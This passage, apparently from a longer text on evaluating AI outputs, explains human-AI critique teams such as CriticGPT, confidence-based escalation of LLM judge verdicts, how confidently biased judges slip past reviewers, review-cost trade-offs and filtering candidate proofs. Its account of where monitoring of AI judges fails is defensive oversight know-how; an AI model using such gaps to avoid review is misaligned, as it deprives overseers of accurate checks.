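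The contractors who missed so many planted bugs were part of a test of CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024. McAleese and colleagues trained this GPT-4 model to critique code by attaching comments to quoted lines. They then compared critiques written by people, by CriticGPT, and by people working with CriticGPT.

Contractors rated four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, to measure how often critiques contained worthless complaints. They rated on scales from 1 to 7 whether each critique missed a clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick, and whether it contained at least one "fake problem" (an invented bug). They also had a description of a known bug in the code. This method counts critiques that contain an invented bug, so a critique with five invented bugs counts the same as a critique with one.

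In the human-machine teams, the contractor started from the critic's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. On bugs that people had previously found in real ChatGPT answers, the teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone did. The teams' critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks less often than the critic's, but more often than those by people alone. The teams caught about as many bugs as the critic did, so people helped mainly by removing bad comments.

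The critic gave the contractors specific claims to check against quoted lines, which is easier than finding a bug from scratch. Their success is therefore compatible with the experiments on automation bias, even though they saw the machine's work first. They still let some invented claims through, and the teams' critiques contained more of these than critiques by people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", then showed people the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in only 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first test included only answers the critic had flagged. The critic may have helped partly by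 finding these answers and partly by explaining what was wrong, and some people may simply have accepted its verdict.

The critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition programming problems. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct and could not run the code. The critic usually failed to find the bug, so it gave them little to check.

Critics have become much stronger since 2024, but this division of labor still makes sense. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls combining separate human and AI labels "hybridisation". An advantage of hybridisation is that the person never needs to see the AI's answer.

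### Passing on the cases where the judge is unsure

Escalation by confidence means accepting the judge's verdict when it is confident and sending the case to a stronger judge or a person when it is not. The difficulty is deciding how confident is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold $\lambda$ from human labels so that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

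where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreements the user will tolerate. The procedure works as follows:

1. People label a few hundred comparisons (usually 500 in the paper), and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, a program counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it.
3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
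4. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds $\alpha$.

Suppose 200 comparisons lie above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6%, and its upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold passes if the user tolerates 10% disagreement. Because the labelled sample could be unusually favorable, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the main experiments. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the judges met the target about 91% of the time.

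The method needs a good measure of confidence, but a judge's own confidence is usually too high. Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few examples of one annotator's choices, repeated this for several annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on chat answers, this cut the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.22 to 0.10. They also used cheaper judges first and called GPT-4 only when their confidence was too low.

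The judges left about 21% of Chatbot Arena comparisons without a verdict when the target was 80% agreement, and 37% when it was 85%. On summaries, with a target of 90%, they left 44%. These judges are old, and a better one would leave fewer cases. More labels also help, because with a small sample the upper limit is loose and the threshold has to be stricter than necessary. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which escalates cases from the decision model Jev to GPT-6, increasing the labelled sample from 96 to 384 cases cut the median share of escalated cases from 32% to 13%, while the risk of error fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

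The guarantee covers only the verdicts that the system accepts, and the remaining cases are harder for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each chat comparison. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases the judges declined, compared with 90.2% on those they accepted. A single reviewer's answer is therefore less dependable on the cases escalated to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before the judge abstains, which should help when the uncertainty comes from a missing fact. It also flags the remaining cases for human review, but the study did not include that review.

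### Confident mistakes

Escalating uncertain verdicts to human reviewers works well against run-to-run inconsistency but poorly against grading bias. A judge whose verdict keeps changing is usually uncertain, while a biased judge can be confident and wrong every time.

Suppose the shop's judge grades 1,000 replies. It has low confidence in 200 of its verdicts, and 60 of those are wrong. It has high confidence in the other 800, and 40 of those are wrong. In those 40 cases, the reply gives the correct refund period of 14 days but says it starts on the day of the order instead of on delivery. The rubric doesn't mention the starting day, so the judge passes these replies with high confidence.

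The judge is right on 95% of the verdicts it is confident about, which would satisfy a target of 90%. The reviewers see the 200 doubtful replies and correct the 60 mistakes among them. The other 40 mistakes are among the confident verdicts, so the reviewers never see them and have no sign that they exist. Lowering $\alpha$ would not help, because the judge is as confident about these 40 replies as about the good ones.

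A second judge with the same incomplete rubric would also be unlikely to help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't make a biased judge independent, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out.

The shop therefore also needs to check a random sample of the verdicts the judge is confident about. If people grade 100 of the 800, the sample will include five of the 40 mistakes on average, and the chance of missing all of them is below 1%. Once someone notices the pattern, a program can search for every reply that mentions the day of the order. Rarer mistakes are harder to find this way. If only four of the 800 replies had the fault, a sample of 100 would miss all four more than half the time.

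### What each plan costs

The table compares four plans for these 1,000 replies. It assumes that a review takes three minutes and that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Plan | Reviews | Hours | Wrong verdicts left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Review only the 200 doubtful replies | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Review 100 replies at random | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Review the doubtful replies and 100 of the others at random | 300 | 15 | 35 |

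Random review fixes the fewest mistakes per hour, but it is the only quick way to estimate how often the judge is wrong. In the third plan, the shop would estimate an error rate of about 10%, give or take 6 points. Reviewing only the doubtful replies shows that the judge is wrong on 30% of them, but not how often it is wrong on the rest. The last plan takes 50% more time than reviewing the doubtful replies alone. It fixes only five more mistakes directly, but it can help the shop find the other 35.

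Full review is the safest option in the table only because the figures are based on perfect reviewers. If reviewers see the judge's verdict first and correct only 60% of its mistakes, full review takes 50 hours and leaves 40 wrong verdicts. Careful, independent review of the 200 doubtful replies takes ten hours and leaves the same number. Full review still makes sense when there are few cases and each mistake is very serious, but reviewers should then grade each reply before seeing the judge's verdict.

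### When nearly every candidate is wrong

The calculation changes when people are looking for a few good candidates among many bad ones, as mathematicians do when a model produces hundreds of attempted proofs. Nie and colleagues propose limiting the share of valid solutions that the judge wrongly rejects, and then having it reject as many invalid ones as possible. Experts read only what passes. If a share $p$ of the candidates is valid, and the judge rejects a share $r$ of the invalid ones and a share $f$ of the valid ones, the number of expert reviews per valid solution found is

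$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}$$

Their judge, OSVerify, first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller parts of it. It then checks each one separately and classifies it as invented, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. Like the meta-verifier for proofs, it relies on the idea that confirming a named error is easier than finding one. The table applies the formula to the rejection rates Nie and colleagues measured with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, assuming that 5% of the candidates are valid and that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of those.

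| Filter before expert review | Reviews per valid solution, competition problems | Reviews per valid solution, research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Repeated votes by one judge | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained error checker | 3.1 | 8.5 |

Across the experiments, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions experts had to read by 46% on average compared with voting, and by 57% with the trained checker. Adding more votes soon stopped helping, as in the earlier experiments on voting.

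These savings are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used to measure performance. On new problems, a threshold meant to reject 5% of valid solutions might reject more, and the experts would not notice because they never read the rejected solutions.

Randomly checking rejected solutions is a weak safeguard against losing valid ones. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are valid and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of those 50, two or three valid solutions will be among several hundred rejected ones, and a sample of 100 would often miss them. It is more efficient to mix in solutions that experts already know are valid and count how many the judge rejects.
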